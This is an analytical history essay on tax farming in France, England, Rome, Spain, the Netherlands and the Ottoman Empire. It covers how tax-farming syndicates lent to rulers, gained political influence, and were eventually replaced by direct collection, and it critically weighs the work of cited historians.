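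When Colbert set out to finish merging the leases in 1661, other financiers still held some of them, and the law was an obstacle. To prevent collusion, earlier kings had limited the number of investors in a farm and made each of them liable without limit for its debts. Colbert used a special court, the *Chambre de Justice*, to investigate the existing farmers, who were also lenders to the king, then bought them out at low prices or expelled them. He gave the merged leases to people he trusted. By 1668 one group held all the major farms. Ordinances of 1680 and 1681 gave the new company a legal basis, and the arrangement eventually protected the king's lenders.

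After 1681 the financiers who controlled the General Farms lost control only once before the Revolution, during the Scottish financier John Law's short-lived reforms of 1716–1720. Balla and Johnson illustrate the change with two episodes. In 1623 Feydeau faced the crown alone and ended up in exile. In 1697 the General Farmers renegotiated the king's debts as a group and secured 800,000 livres for each of the forty members. Another special court tried financiers in 1716, but it rarely convicted the General Farmers and gave its harshest sentences to people without their connections.

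This protection depended on the company's members sticking together as well as on its size. If the farmers threatened to stop lending, the king could try to buy off one or two of them. The company reduced this risk by taking money from many investors while leaving the decisions to a few people. Outside investors bought shares in a farmer's place but had no vote. A small inner committee decided when to withhold funds, and the chemist Antoine Lavoisier, a General Farmer, waited fifteen years for a seat on it. By 1768 the company had a capital fund of 92 million livres, compared with an annual lease price of 132 million.

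### The company's notes

The company could lend the king more than its own capital. When he borrowed from it, or told it to pay one of his other creditors, it could raise the money by issuing short-term notes called *billets des fermes*. Private investors bought and sold these notes, which carried the company's name and therefore its credit. In effect, people who would not have trusted the king lent to him through the company.

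By 1697 the notes in circulation were worth as much as everything the three largest farms had lent the crown between 1600 and 1640. Lavoisier estimated the total at 60 million livres in 1762, 48.5 million in 1767 and 60 million in 1770.

The notes, worth 60 million livres, came to less than 3 percent of the royal debt in 1764, which Johnson's article puts at 2.3 billion. Elsewhere in the article, Johnson overstates the company's share as about half by taking the debt to be 124 million, which Balla and Johnson give as the yearly cost of servicing it. The company did supply a larger share of the crown's long-term borrowing, lending 244 million livres between 1750 and 1768, more than a quarter of the total.

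The notes mattered more than their size suggests because they fell due quickly and helped the crown pay interest on its other debts. If the company stopped honouring them, the king would soon miss payments to people who had nothing to do with tax farming. In 1783 the finance minister cancelled the farmers' lease, and they used this threat to get it back.

The company went on lending after the government failed to pay on the notes in 1759, 1761 and 1770, although it stopped issuing new notes for a while. Johnson explains this with a theory in which lenders accept partial repayment in hard times and punish only defaults without a good excuse. The Seven Years' War was a plausible excuse for the first two. But it is easy to decide in hindsight that an unpunished default must have been excusable, so these episodes are weak evidence for the theory. They still show that the company was more forgiving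 than the lenders in Johnson and Koyama's model, who never lend again after a single default.

### England's Great Farm

Elizabeth I could keep tax farms competitive because she borrowed little. She stopped borrowing abroad in the 1570s, kept her spending down and sold crown land. James I, who succeeded her in 1603, inherited a war with Spain, had a large family to support and spent more on rewarding his followers. He could not borrow abroad, and the London merchants and nobles who might lend to him had limited funds.

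In 1604 James I's government merged the main customs duties into the Great Farm. Robert Ashton describes the farm as a reward for meeting the crown's demand for loans, which only syndicates of businessmen could do. The syndicate that held the Great Farm gradually took over other customs farms, including the silk duties in 1621 and the petty customs on cloth and other goods in 1632.

The annual rent of the Great Farm rose from £112,400 at the start to £172,500 by 1638, an increase of 53 percent before adjusting for inflation. By 1640 the Great Farm and the smaller customs farms together provided 37 percent of the king's revenue. But the crown spent much of the rent before it arrived. James I usually borrowed against the current year's rent or the next year's, while Charles I borrowed against rents several years ahead.

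In 1621 Sir Dudley Digges, a member of Parliament, proposed splitting up the customs farm, arguing that smaller farmers would be "more industrious". Parliament also wanted to cut off the king's credit, which the syndicate supplied. It attacked the farmers again in 1629, shortly before Charles began governing without Parliament.

Lending so far ahead made sense only if Charles stayed in power. In 1641 Parliament cancelled the farmers' leases and refused to repay what he owed them. Charles needed the syndicate, so he had reason to keep his promises to it, but his opponents had no such reason. The loan condition leaves out this danger because it assumes that the borrower will also be the one who decides whether to repay.

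But Parliament had not found a better way to borrow. That same year it dismissed three London aldermen as customs commissioners because they could not or would not lend it another £70,000 against future receipts.

### Where rulers could borrow elsewhere

The Dutch provinces borrowed from lenders who had no part in tax collection. They raised the loans against the proceeds of the common means, a set of taxes that included an excise on almost every commodity. Cities controlled Holland's provincial assembly, which gave lenders some confidence that it would spend their money sensibly and pay them on time. Holland did not need large advances from its tax farmers, so it lost little by replacing them every six months or year.

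Spain's kings relied on American silver and loans from Genoese bankers. Towns farmed out many of the taxes, and the historian Regina Grafe, cited by Johnson and Koyama, describes the market for these farms as competitive. Philip II repeatedly defaulted on his Genoese lenders, but they too could act together to withhold credit, so he had to settle with them. Lenders who acted together could evidently discipline a king without also collecting his taxes.

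Johnson and Koyama treat these four states as support for their theory, since the two that relied on inside finance moved to syndicates and the two with other lenders kept competitive farms. But the Dutch and the Spanish also left much of their tax collection to provinces and towns. In Castile, an assembly called the Cortes set how much each city owed, and the town council decided how to raise it. A king who did not run the auctions could not easily have merged the farms, even if he badly needed a loan. Four cases are too few to separate the effects of credit and local control.

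The Ottoman Empire, the fifth case, does not fit the pattern easily. In 1597–98 the sultan borrowed about twice his revenue, yet no syndicate emerged. Competitive tax farming expanded in the early seventeenth century, and the state broke contracts freely. A farmer who would not match a better offer lost his farm, and in 1618 four partnerships held the Salonica salt works in turn. Balla and Johnson argue that Ottoman farmers could not pool enough capital to resist. A partnership ended when a partner died, and Islamic inheritance law divided his property among many heirs, so investors kept their partnerships small. If that is right, a ruler's need for credit led to a syndicate only where financiers could form one.

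The changes within England and France are stronger evidence than the comparison between states. English customs farming went from several competing farmers to one syndicate within a year or so of a frugal queen's death, and Ashton ties the new farm directly to the king's loans. In France, the mergers followed the collapse of outside borrowing in 1559, although it took more than a century to reach a single company. White attributes France's long reliance on tax farmers partly to the cost of borrowing elsewhere and partly to the difficulty of monitoring salaried collectors, so a king who wanted to dismiss the General Farmers had to solve both problems at once.

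## How tax farmers gained political power

Besides lending to rulers, many tax farmers gained influence over ministers, judges and courtiers. How they did this depended on who held power over the farms.

### Gifts to the finance minister

Johnson reports that by 1726 France's General Farmers customarily offered the minister responsible for their lease a large gift of money, known as a *pot-de-vin*, whenever the crown signed a new one. Cardinal Fleury, Louis XV's chief minister, received 300,000 livres per lease in six equal instalments. If a minister left office early, his successor collected the remaining instalments.

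The farmers could easily afford this. Félix calculates in *Why did Chambres de Justice disappear in 18th-century France* (2018) that their profits averaged 61 million livres on each of the five leases between 1726 and 1756, so the gift cost them about half of one percent of that profit. Because the instalments went to whoever held the office, a new minister had a small reason to keep the existing lease.

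The payments were so regular that they look more like a benefit of the minister's office than bribes for particular favours, though Johnson calls them bribes. They also did not guarantee the farmers good terms. For the 1774 lease, the farmers paid the minister, Terray, the usual 300,000 livres and added 22,000 in pensions for his family, but he raised the rent by about 15 percent. His successor, Turgot, was the first minister to refuse the payment.

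### Shares for the court

The General Farmers' outside investors included some of the most powerful people in France. The French called an investor's share in a farmer's place a *croupe* and its holder a *croupier*. Legay explains in *Croupe, croupier* that some croupiers were ordinary lenders who helped a farmer raise his capital. The king or the finance minister forced other croupiers on him, and the minister set their fraction of the place's income, usually between an eighth and a third.

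In 1776 a bestselling book that purported to be Terray's memoirs printed a list of the croupiers. Legay considers the list genuine, partly because it correctly names the farmers who held office in 1774 and leaves gaps where the compiler lacked information. The king held half of one farmer's place and a quarter of each of two others, or one whole place out of sixty in total. Louis XV's daughters, two of his grandsons, several of his mistresses, his architect and his dentist also had shares. Terray had none, but two of his relatives held a quarter of a place each. The list also included the chief clerk of the finance ministry, whose department dealt with the company.

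Shares in the company gave courtiers and officials a much stronger reason than the king to defend it. Johnson suggests that the crown may have left the company alone in the eighteenth century because the king owned part of it, but the sums involved make this doubtful. Under the 1774 lease, a place brought in about 270,000 livres a year, by Lavoisier's calculation, while the company's rent was 152 million. If the crown had raised the rent by 1 percent, the treasury would have gained about 1.5 million livres a year and the king would have lost about 25,000 from his place. A courtier with a quarter of a place would have lost about 6,000 and gained nothing.

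Félix treats the croupes mainly as a burden on the farmers. Ministers imposed many more of them in the 1750s and 1760s on the farmers, who resented sharing their profits with royal favourites. The croupes also made it harder to raise capital and let information about the company's returns leak. Both views can be right, since a courtier who had forced his way into the company still wanted it to make money. But neither Johnson nor Félix identifies a decision that a croupier changed, so the list is better evidence of a conflict of interest than of its effects.

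### The juries that tried Roman governors

A Roman governor could restrain the *publicani* in his province, but he might be tried for his conduct when he came home. Rome had created a permanent court in 149 BC that, according to Dickinson College Commentaries' *The Roman Extortion Court*, tried magistrates accused of embezzlement. The jurors were originally senators, like the defendants.

In about 123 BC the tribune Gaius Gracchus gave the jury seats to the equestrians, the wealthy order just below the Senate. Most *publicani* were equestrians, so a governor who offended the tax farmers could now face a jury drawn from their order. *The Publicani and the Governors of Asia* (Wang 2023) adds that his law also seems to have shielded tax contractors from prosecution for extortion, although the surviving inscription is damaged and scholars disagree about what it means.

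The best-known victim is Publius Rutilius Rufus. He served under Quintus Mucius Scaevola, the governor of Asia, a province in what is now western Turkey, and the two men stopped many of the tax farmers' abuses. After his return, an equestrian jury convicted Rutilius of extortion, probably in 92 BC. He lost his property and went into exile in Smyrna, a city in the province he had supposedly robbed. Almost all ancient writers regarded the verdict as the tax farmers' revenge.

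Muñiz Coello (2019), in *P. Rutilio, los Escauros y la provincia de Asia*, questions this account. One ancient source names the accuser as Apicius, a rich man notorious for his luxury. In another, a descendant of Marcus Aemilius Scaurus names Scaurus as the prosecutor. Scaurus was the leading senator of the day and an old rival of Rutilius. Modern historians have tended to dismiss the descendant's claim because he had a reputation for carelessness and loose living. Muñiz Coello objects that they are judging the man rather than his claim, and that most of the surviving writers admired both Scaurus and the old senatorial nobility.

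If Scaurus was behind the prosecution, the trial was partly a feud between two senators, though he would still have needed equestrian jurors to convict. The case is good evidence that an official who crossed the tax farmers was in danger from these juries, but weaker evidence that the tax farmers planned the prosecution.

The equestrians controlled the court for only about a generation. A law of 89 BC mixed the juries, the dictator Sulla returned them to the senators in 81 BC, and from 70 BC the two orders shared the seats with a third group. The *publicani* found other ways to attack a governor. By the late 70s BC, a fine of 20,000 talents that Sulla had imposed on the province of Asia had grown, with interest, into a debt of 120,000. Lucullus, then its governor, capped interest at 1 percent a month and barred creditors from taking more than a quarter of a debtor's income. Wang writes that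 the *publicani*, who had made many of the loans, bribed tribunes to bring accusations against Lucullus in Rome. He later lost his command, though no direct evidence links the *publicani* to that decision.

The tax farmers did not always win. Some time after Rome took over Asia, they seized the revenue from lakes that belonged to the goddess Artemis at Ephesus. The city sent a man named Artemidorus to Rome to complain, and he got the lakes back. Wang thinks he went to the Senate because an equestrian jury would have been useless. But some senators had invested in the tax farmers' contracts, as Kiser and Kane point out in *The Perils of Privatization*, so the Senate was not a reliable opponent of the tax farmers either.

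### The Asian contract of 61 BC

In 61 BC the company that had won the contract to collect Asia's taxes asked the Senate to cancel it, saying that its members had bid too much in the heat of the auction. Crassus, one of the richest politicians in Rome, had encouraged them to ask. Carbone's *Roman Taxation and Monetary Production* quotes a translated letter in which Cicero called the demand disgraceful and "a confession of rash speculation". Cicero spoke in favour of it anyway, because he feared that a refusal would turn the equestrians against the Senate.

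Carbone and Wang both write that the Senate agreed. That is hard to reconcile with another letter, from 60 BC, in which Cicero says that Cato opposed the request and prevailed. Julius Caesar, as consul in 59 BC, cancelled a third of the company's debt and warned its members not to bid so recklessly again. He would have had little to grant if the Senate had already agreed.

The Greek historian Polybius had described requests for relief as a normal part of the Senate's business a century earlier. The company's losses may have been real, since an ancient commentary on one of Cicero's speeches attributes them to enemy raids. Carbone notes that no rival company seems to have protested, perhaps because the contract was unattractive even at two-thirds of the price. The reduction may therefore have brought the rent closer to what the province could pay.

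Relief of this kind can ruin an auction. Suppose a province is worth 90 to every bidder, but one company expects its friends to get its payment cut by a third. It can bid 120, beat rivals who stop at 90, and end up paying 80. The state gets less than an honest bidder would have paid, and the contract goes to the company with the best connections.

Cicero wrote to his brother Quintus, then governor of Asia, that the *publicani* were the greatest obstacle to governing well. If Quintus opposed them, he would set their whole order against the Senate, but if he gave in, he would ruin the people he was supposed to protect. Cicero advised him to satisfy the tax farmers without letting them destroy the province, and admitted that this might take superhuman virtue.

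### Lending to a king who would not call Parliament

The English customs farmers mattered politically because their loans allowed Charles I to govern without Parliament. Parliament's main hold over a king was his need for money. In 1625 the House of Commons voted to let Charles have the most important customs duties for one year, instead of for life as kings usually did. He went on collecting them without permission. In March 1629 the Commons declared that anyone who helped to levy the duties was an enemy of the kingdom. Charles dissolved Parliament and did not call another for eleven years.

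The tax farmers collected the disputed duties for Charles I and lent him money. This weakened Parliament's hold over him, though the loans alone would not have been enough for him to rule without it. He also greatly reduced his costs by making peace with France and Spain, and raised money through other unpopular levies, such as ship money, a charge on towns and counties to pay for the navy. When he went to war with the Scots in 1639, he could no longer manage without Parliament, and he had to summon it the following year.

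The farmers had little obvious control over royal policy. Johnson writes that the early Stuart kings often broke their agreements with tax farmers to avoid repaying them. But the farmers had a stake in the Crown's constitutional dispute with Parliament, since a king who depended on Parliament for money would have needed them less. That made them an obvious target for Parliament, which cancelled their leases in 1641.

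### Ottoman farms held for life

In 1695, the Ottoman sultan began selling life leases on tax farms, which created a large group of people with a long-term interest in tax farming. In the early years, his officials auctioned 150 to 300 new leases a year. Balla and Johnson estimate that one to two thousand people held life leases during the eighteenth century, with another five to ten thousand financiers and smaller tax farmers working under them. Only Muslims could hold a life lease, but Jews, Greeks and Armenians could finance one.

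Many of the largest holders were officials and courtiers in Istanbul who sublet the tax collection. The people beneath them had often been short-term tax farmers under the old system and now kept their positions for longer. In the provinces, some families gained considerable local power. Muhammad Chalabi Tahazade, a leading figure in Aleppo, held nearly a fifth of all life-grant lands, presumably meaning those around the city.

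A life lease was supposed to return to the state when the holder died, so the treasury could sell it again. But some families passed their leases on to the next generation, and some holders stopped sending money to Istanbul. The most extreme case was Ali Pasha of Yanina, a former bandit who controlled at least a thousand revenue estates. He conducted his own foreign policy and charged merchants for protection.

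Tax farming only partly explains this independence, since Ali Pasha had conquered some of his estates and other provincial leaders also gained power while the empire was at war. The sultan had also broken the agreement. In 1714 he withdrew the life leases in most provinces, and three years later restored them at nearly 50 percent above the original prices. Holders who expected to lose their leases had less reason to obey the terms.

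Balla and Johnson point out that the sultan could remove any one holder but could not pursue thousands of them at once. The sultan exiled Tahazade in 1775, and a later sultan's agents killed Ali Pasha in 1822 and sent his head to Istanbul. The government did not finish removing the independent provincial lords until about 1840.

### What rulers took from the farmers

After wars, when taxpayers were poor and the king's lenders were rich, French crowds and pamphleteers called for *chambres de justice* like the one Colbert had used. Félix finds that these courts mainly pursued the *traitants*, financiers who sold government offices on the king's behalf. Every lease from 1726 on exempted the General Farmers from such courts.

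Ministers could hurt the farmers more by changing the terms of their leases. When the Nine Years' War began in 1688, tax revenue fell and collection costs rose. By the end of 1691, one of the two companies that held the farms had lost 12.5 million livres. The finance minister Pontchartrain merged the two companies under a new lease at 61 million livres a year, a price he based on the treasury's needs. He told the forty farmers that the king would bear the losses and reward them for their work. Over the next six years, the taxes brought in about 52 million livres less than the lease price, and the farmers shared a reward of perhaps 800,000 livres.

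Félix describes this as direct collection disguised as a tax farm. The crown kept up the pretence because it needed the farmers' credit. The next lease, which ran from 1697 to 1703, made a profit of 11.6 million livres, of which Pontchartrain's successor, Chamillart, let the farmers keep 2 million.

Balla and Johnson's claim that the General Farmers lost control only once between 1681 and the Revolution therefore needs some qualification. The farmers kept their places in the 1690s, but ministers decided how much they earned. They could still refuse to collect a tax, though. In 1703 they refused to include the customs in their next lease, and a few years later, after a fiscal crisis and a terrible winter, nobody would take a lease. The crown had to collect the taxes itself until Louis XIV died in 1715.

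Fleury revived the farm in 1726, after a decade of defaults and failed reforms. According to Félix's figures, the farmers' fortunes then changed completely.

| Lease | Each farmer's yearly reward or profit (livres) | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1692–97 | About 3,300 | Crown bears the losses and pays a reward |
| 1697–1703 | About 8,300 | Crown takes most of the profit afterwards |
| 1726–32 | About 178,000 | Farmers keep the profit |
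| 1744–50 | About 325,000 | Farmers keep the profit |
| 1762–68 | About 332,000 | Crown taxes the profit at 10 percent from 1764 |
| 1774–80 | About 270,000 | Crown takes a share of the profit |

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the change, because the later figures include salaries and interest on the farmers' capital, and the livre had lost about 40 percent of its value by 1726. But the profits distributed under the 1726 lease alone came to about 104,000 livres a year for each farmer, many times what Chamillart had allowed.

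### When each side had the advantage

The General Farms had a monopoly in both periods, so monopoly alone cannot explain this change. In the 1690s the farmers were losing money and needed the king to rescue them. After 1726 the taxes brought in far more than the rent, and Fleury wanted stability more than a higher rent. War did not always favour the king, either. The lease of 1744–50 began during a war, and the farmers did very well out of it.

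The farmers' position grew stronger in 1756, when the crown made them advance 60 million livres at the start of the lease. A minister who wanted to dismiss them now had to find the money to repay them. When a minister tried to cancel their lease in 1783, they recovered it in sixteen days. Ministers could still reduce the farmers' profits at the next renewal, as Terray did, and could delay payment on the company's notes.

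Roman tax farmers had power over politicians who needed equestrian support and governors who had to worry about what would happen to them in Rome, but much less over a general with an army. In 84 BC Sulla demanded five years of taxes from the cities of Asia, plus the cost of his war, and collected the money without them. Many of them had probably died in the massacre of Romans and Italians there four years earlier. But the tax farmers soon regained their position by lending the cities money to pay Sulla, and within a few years they were collecting the province's taxes again.

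Tax farmers were most vulnerable when power passed to people who owed them nothing and did not need their loans, because their usual protections then became liabilities. Parliament punished the English customs farmers for the services that had made them valuable to Charles I. In France, the General Farmers had used gifts and shares to win friends at court, but that court no longer existed by 1794. The revolutionary government executed Lavoisier and 27 other tax farmers on 8 May, and Félix puts the total for that spring at 39.

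## How states took tax collection back, and what it cost

A government that wanted to take a tax back from tax farmers needed their records and trained staff. It also had to find another lender and keep revenue from collapsing in the meantime. Getting rid of the farmers did not meet these needs. The English Parliament cancelled the customs farmers' leases in 1641, but the crown was leasing the customs again by 1662. In France, successive ministers tried to replace or shrink the General Farms company, but it survived until the Revolution.

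### Did farming weaken the state?

Historians disagree about whether years of tax farming left states less able to collect taxes themselves. One view is that farming let rulers avoid building an administration. A king who received his rent from the tax farmers on time didn't need his own customs officers, and the longer he went without them, the harder it became to set up a customs service.

In 2006, Johnson made a version of this argument about France. The General Farms company protected itself so well that ministers could not reform the taxes it collected, and they added new ones alongside them instead. The company's share of royal revenue fell from 40 percent in 1753 to 30 percent in the 1780s. Over the century, tax revenue rose from 17 to 22 percent of national income in Britain but fell as a share of national income in France. The company can be only part of the reason for that difference,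 because it collected less than half of French revenue.

In a later article, Johnson and Koyama argue that the effect of tax farming depended on how the ruler farmed the tax. In their view, auctions weakened the motive for standardisation, while syndicates strengthened it. Standardisation means making taxes, laws and measures uniform so that other people can check the work or do it themselves.

In the earlier example, the farm was worth between 60 and 100 to different collectors, largely because some knew the local measures and tolls better than others. Suppose the crown now imposes one set of measures and rules, and the range narrows to 84–100. The farm is then worth 84 to the crown if it collects the tax itself, and 92 to a syndicate with average costs.

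| How the crown collects | Crown receives before | Crown receives after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction with nine bidders | 92 | 96.8 | 4.8 |
| Bargain with one syndicate | 70 | 88 | 18 |
| Direct collection | 60 | 84 | 24 |

Standardising the local rules adds little to the crown's revenue under an auction, because the auction already finds a collector who understands them. A syndicate pays much more after the change, partly because its own costs fall and partly because the crown can now do a passable job alone and so bargains harder. If standardising cost the crown 10 per lease, it would be worth doing under a syndicate but not under an auction.

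The crown gains most when it collects the tax itself. Johnson and Koyama's argument is therefore about syndicates and auctions, and is no reason to think that a ruler who wanted state capacity should have hired a syndicate instead of officials.

Standardisation also makes the syndicate easier to replace. The gap between what the farm is worth to the syndicate and to the crown has shrunk from 20 to 8, so a king who defaults now loses 2 in the rest of the current lease and 4 in each later one. At a patience of 0.9, the largest safe loan falls from 95 to 38. A debt of 60, which used to be safe, is now large enough to tempt him to default. Johnson and Koyama conclude that syndicate farming helped create the conditions that ended it.

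It is less clear why a king would do this on purpose. He had turned to the syndicate because he needed loans, and standardisation cuts what he can borrow by 57 while adding 18 to each lease. A king at peace might accept that, but one losing a war probably would not. The syndicate's profit falls from 10 to 4, so it had reason to object. Johnson and Koyama think the farmers saw the danger, and they interpret the company's ties to the court as an attempt to protect itself.

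### What the French edicts can tell us

Johnson and Koyama test the argument by counting royal rulings that changed the rules on five subjects between 1500 and 1749: land registers, lords' courts, tolls, forced labour, and weights and measures. They take the rulings from a treatise on the rights of French lords that Joseph Renauldon, himself a lord, published in 1765.

The number jumps after outside borrowing failed in 1559, when the crown began merging its farms, and again after 1661, when Colbert was putting together the General Farms. From 1659, for example, a series of rulings gave an independent notary charge of the survey behind each land register, which made it harder for a lord to alter what his tenants owed. The count excludes other reforms of the period, such as a 1673 ordinance that required merchants to keep account books and, if they went bankrupt, to produce them in court on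 pain of death.

But a ruling is only evidence of what the crown wanted. In 1579, and in at least nine other years up to 1714, the crown demanded that lords prove their right to collect tolls, which suggests that many ignored it. Colbert told the king in 1665 that he hoped to bring the whole kingdom under the same laws and measures. One of his main achievements in this field was publishing a guide to the many measures in use, which would have helped merchants cope with the variety but did not reduce it. In 1713, according to Johnson, 39 litres of salt cost 45 livres in Paris and 60 in the surrounding region.

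The timing also doesn't match the theory as closely as it should. The crown kept auctioning its farms for about a century after 1559, so the first jump fits the growth of borrowing from tax farmers better than the end of competition. The second jump came while a minister was rewriting commercial, civil and criminal law as well as the tax leases, and he might have done so without a syndicate. Johnson and Koyama think Renauldon was more likely to leave out rulings against lords than to exaggerate them. But the totals never exceed about 20 in any quarter-century, so a few omissions could change the pattern.

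The Dutch Republic and Spain offer some support as contrasting cases, since both kept competitive tax farms and did little to make their taxes uniform. The historian Marjolein 't Hart, whom Johnson and Koyama quote, writes that new methods of public borrowing remained a provincial matter in the Netherlands, whereas England could build its national debt on nationwide taxes. But the seven Dutch provinces each ran their own finances, so they would have found it hard to agree on a single tax system however they collected the money.

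The French crown seems to have tried harder to standardise as its farms merged, but it had much less success. That may be one reason France took another century to do what England did in 1671.

### England takes back the customs

English tax farming continued after 1641, although Johnson's 2006 article gives that year as its end. His article with Koyama corrects the date. Parliament leased out the excise in 1650, and it borrowed against the customs much as the king had done. The surviving customs farmers returned with the monarchy in 1660.

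Parliament had also collected customs directly, through commissioners it appointed from 1643. This arrangement lasted until 1662, when the commissioners then in office took the customs on lease, as SNAC's *Commissioners of His Majesty's Customs* (2016) records. The crown therefore had nearly twenty years of direct collection to learn from, and men who had run the customs both directly and under lease.

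The last customs farmers' interest ended on 29 September 1671, according to a Treasury record on British History Online. The crown had planned to lease the customs to a new syndicate under William Bucknall, which already farmed the excise, but Bucknall fell out with Thomas Clifford, one of the ministers in charge of the Treasury. Charles Bertie, secretary to a later head of the Treasury, wrote that the syndicate thought it controlled both taxes and would lend only on terms very bad for the king. The talks broke down, and the crown appointed a salaried Board of Customs.

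Ministers tried throughout the 1670s to arrange a new customs farm, which is hard to reconcile with Johnson and Koyama's view that the break was inevitable because the English crown now had little to lose by collecting for itself. The Earl of Danby, who ran the Treasury from 1673 to 1678, thought that giving up farming would be disastrous until the crown had something to replace the farmers' loans. Johnson and Koyama reply that the crown could no longer credibly promise to repay such loans. They may be right, but a quarrel over terms still determined when the break came.

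The Treasury accounts in British History Online's *Introduction* to the records for these years allow a before-and-after comparison. The farmers owed £400,000 a year in rent, from which they deducted rebates, rewards and fees. The table shows what reached the crown or its creditors, excluding separate duties on wine.

| Year ending 29 September | Who collected | Customs money paid over |
|---|---|---|
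| 1669 | Farmers | £367,790 |
| 1670 | Farmers | £370,973 |
| 1671 | Farmers | £341,047 |
| 1672 | Salaried commissioners | £462,658 |
| 1673 | Salaried commissioners | £430,015 |

The average rose 24 percent, from about £360,000 to £446,000. Even compared with the full rent before deductions, the commissioners did about 12 percent better, although England went to war with the Dutch in 1672. But two years is a short period, and trade may have been recovering from the previous Dutch war, which ended in 1667. The farmers also received an unusually large rebate of nearly £68,000 in their last year, which makes the old system look worse than it normally was. And the crown now carried the risk, so it took the whole loss when payments fell by about £33,000 in the second year.

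An early English pamphlet in the Distant Reader collection warned that the first year of direct collection would go badly, because farmers about to lose their lease could fill the market with goods that would keep, leaving the crown little to tax for a year or more. It cited the salt farm as a recent example. If the customs farmers tried this in 1671, it did little damage, since the commissioners' first year was the better of the two.

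The start was probably smooth mainly because so little changed. The historian C. D. Chandaman found that the new board took over the farmers' junior staff and local offices almost intact, presumably along with their records. This complicates the dispute over capacity, because much of the ability to collect English customs had developed within the farmers' organisation, and the crown acquired it by taking over as employer. England's taxes had also been more uniform than France's since the Middle Ages. The English case therefore cannot show that dealing with a syndicate led the crown to build anything new.

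Direct collection also wasted money. Ministers kept old customs posts as rewards for their friends, who drew the pay while other people did the work. The historian Michael Braddick estimates that this practice accounted for perhaps a sixth of the cost of collection in the ports outside London.

### Living without the farmers' loans

When the customs farm ended in 1671, the crown did not replace the farmers' credit. Excluding loans secured on parliamentary taxes, Charles II had borrowed about £525,000 in the farm's last year, more than a full year's customs rent. Three months after the lease ended, his government stopped repaying its bankers, in what is known as the Stop of the Exchequer. The editor of the Treasury records calls it the first acknowledged bankruptcy in English history.

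By the same editor's estimate, the crown had spent about £20.2 million since 1660 and taken in £18.1 million, so it already owed more than £2 million. Dismissing the farmers did not cause the default, but it meant the crown could no longer borrow from them just as it was ruining its reputation with another group of lenders.

The crown was still far from a settled policy. In 1671 it began collecting a much smaller tax, new duties on lawsuits, through its own officials, who paid in roughly £19,700 a year. In October 1672, a year after it had stopped farming the customs, it leased these duties out. The lease brought in only about £17,700 a year after deductions, which included more than £4,500 of interest over three years on money the farmers had advanced. The crown apparently accepted less revenue to get cash early.

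The excise farmers also stayed on as lenders, and in 1677 they advanced £250,000. The crown took the excise back in 1683 and set up a permanent board to run it, according to a catalogue entry on Archives Hub. Here too it had something to build on, because it had kept its own Excise Office while farmers held the tax. In January 1672 the Treasury approved a salary bill of £2,311 for one quarter.

The excise later brought in more. The rents listed for the year to June 1673 total about £476,000, while receipts in the year to June 1690 were £614,919, according to British History Online's *Excise Commissioners' Cash Account*. The second figure is 29 percent higher, but it comes from seventeen years later and measures money collected rather than rent. The excise farm's yield just before 1683 would be a fairer starting point.

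According to the University of Warwick lecture slides *Alcohol and the fiscal military state*, the excise service had grown to employ a third of all government officials by 1725 and chose its recruits by examination. By 1783, Britain had more tax collectors than Anglican clergymen. The historian John Brewer, quoted in *Dissecting the Sinews of Power*, says excise officers had the best reputation of any government revenue officials. These figures date from decades after the takeover, and Britain had fought several expensive wars in between, so the takeover accounts for only some of the growth.

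The government found a replacement for the farmers' credit after the revolution of 1688, which gave Parliament control of spending. From 1693 Parliament guaranteed the repayment of government loans, and the Bank of England, founded in 1694, began making long-term loans. Investors could sell their loans to one another, which made them more willing to lend. Officials still occasionally talked about leasing out the customs or the excise, but the government no longer needed a syndicate's money.

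England therefore took its largest tax back more than twenty years before it had a good substitute for the farmers' loans. In the meantime, it managed by defaulting on its bankers and borrowing from the excise farmers for another twelve years.

Priks credits direct collection with a dramatic improvement in English public finances. In later work with April Linton, Kiser argues instead that efficiency did not rise when farming ended, because roads and communications were still too poor for a government to supervise its customs officers well. The customs accounts slightly support Priks's view. But most of the improvement came after 1688, when Parliament's guarantee and new taxes also contributed, and no one has separated their effects from the effect of changing collectors.

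### Why France kept failing

France's first serious attempt at direct collection after the death of Louis XIV was part of a much larger experiment by John Law. From 1716 he tried to replace the crown's old creditors with a central bank and shares in a trading company. He also tried to merge the taxes into one system, with new districts and fewer minor duties, such as those on playing cards and pit coal. He appointed thirty members of the General Farms to run this system.

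In the summer of 1720 the public lost confidence in the notes of Law's bank, and by the end of the year his scheme had collapsed. Law had temporarily replaced the farmers' credit, but he had never found anyone to replace the farmers themselves. The government turned back to the original farmers, the only people it considered competent to collect the taxes and deal with the aftermath. By 1723 they were running the farms again as managers with a share in the proceeds, and from 1726 they held a proper lease.

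Half a century later, the General Farms was also one of the crown's main lenders. Turgot, who took charge of the finances in 1774, ordered audits of the company and planned to pay off its notes gradually. Tax rates were already climbing steeply, so he could not raise much more from the existing taxes, and the company refused to lend him more. Grain riots broke out in the provinces, and by the middle of 1776 his enemies, many of them General Farmers, had forced him from office.

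His successor, Jacques Necker, bought some of the farmers out. When the lease ended in 1780, he split the farms into three parts and cut the number of General Farmers from sixty to forty. He paid the twenty who left 1.56 million livres each, a total of 31.2 million. He raised the money by selling the right to manage the taxes he had separated from the company. The company did not resist, because nobody lost an investment.

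Johnson's calculation that Necker came out 81.2 million livres ahead is misleading because it counts 62.4 million in security deposits from the forty remaining farmers, at 1.56 million each. The crown eventually had to return these deposits, so they were closer to a loan than a profit. The other 18.8 million was what remained of the new managers' 50 million payment after the buyouts. If that payment was also a deposit, Necker made no profit and had only exchanged some creditors for others.

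In return for the company's cooperation, he also made a concession that the sum does not include. He agreed to a law that allowed only the sons of current farmers to become General Farmers. Private managers still collected the taxes with their own staff, and the company, though smaller, had more legal protection than before.

In October 1783, the finance minister Henri d'Ormesson tried to take back tax collection without compensation by cancelling the company's lease. Investors could see that the company was about to lose its income, and holders of 30 million livres of its short-term notes demanded their money at once. The company refused to pay. Thirty of the tax farmers warned Louis XVI what a default on the notes would do to his other debts. The king dismissed d'Ormesson and restored the lease, within a week according to Johnson and after sixteen days according to another account.

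The king retreated because of the sums involved. If the farmers' deposits still stood at 62.4 million livres, ending the lease meant finding about 92 million, including the notes, at short notice. A few years earlier, interest and repayments on the crown's long-term debt had cost about 208 million in one year. D'Ormesson had no new lender ready and no staff of his own to send to the customs posts. The next minister, Calonne, gave the company four more places.

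Keeping the tax farmers was expensive too. By Johnson's figures, the French crown paid about 3 percentage points more interest than the British government on similar short-term debt between 1745 and 1789. White argues that it was also still losing tax revenue to the farmers. These costs continued every year because the crown could not afford to buy out the company.

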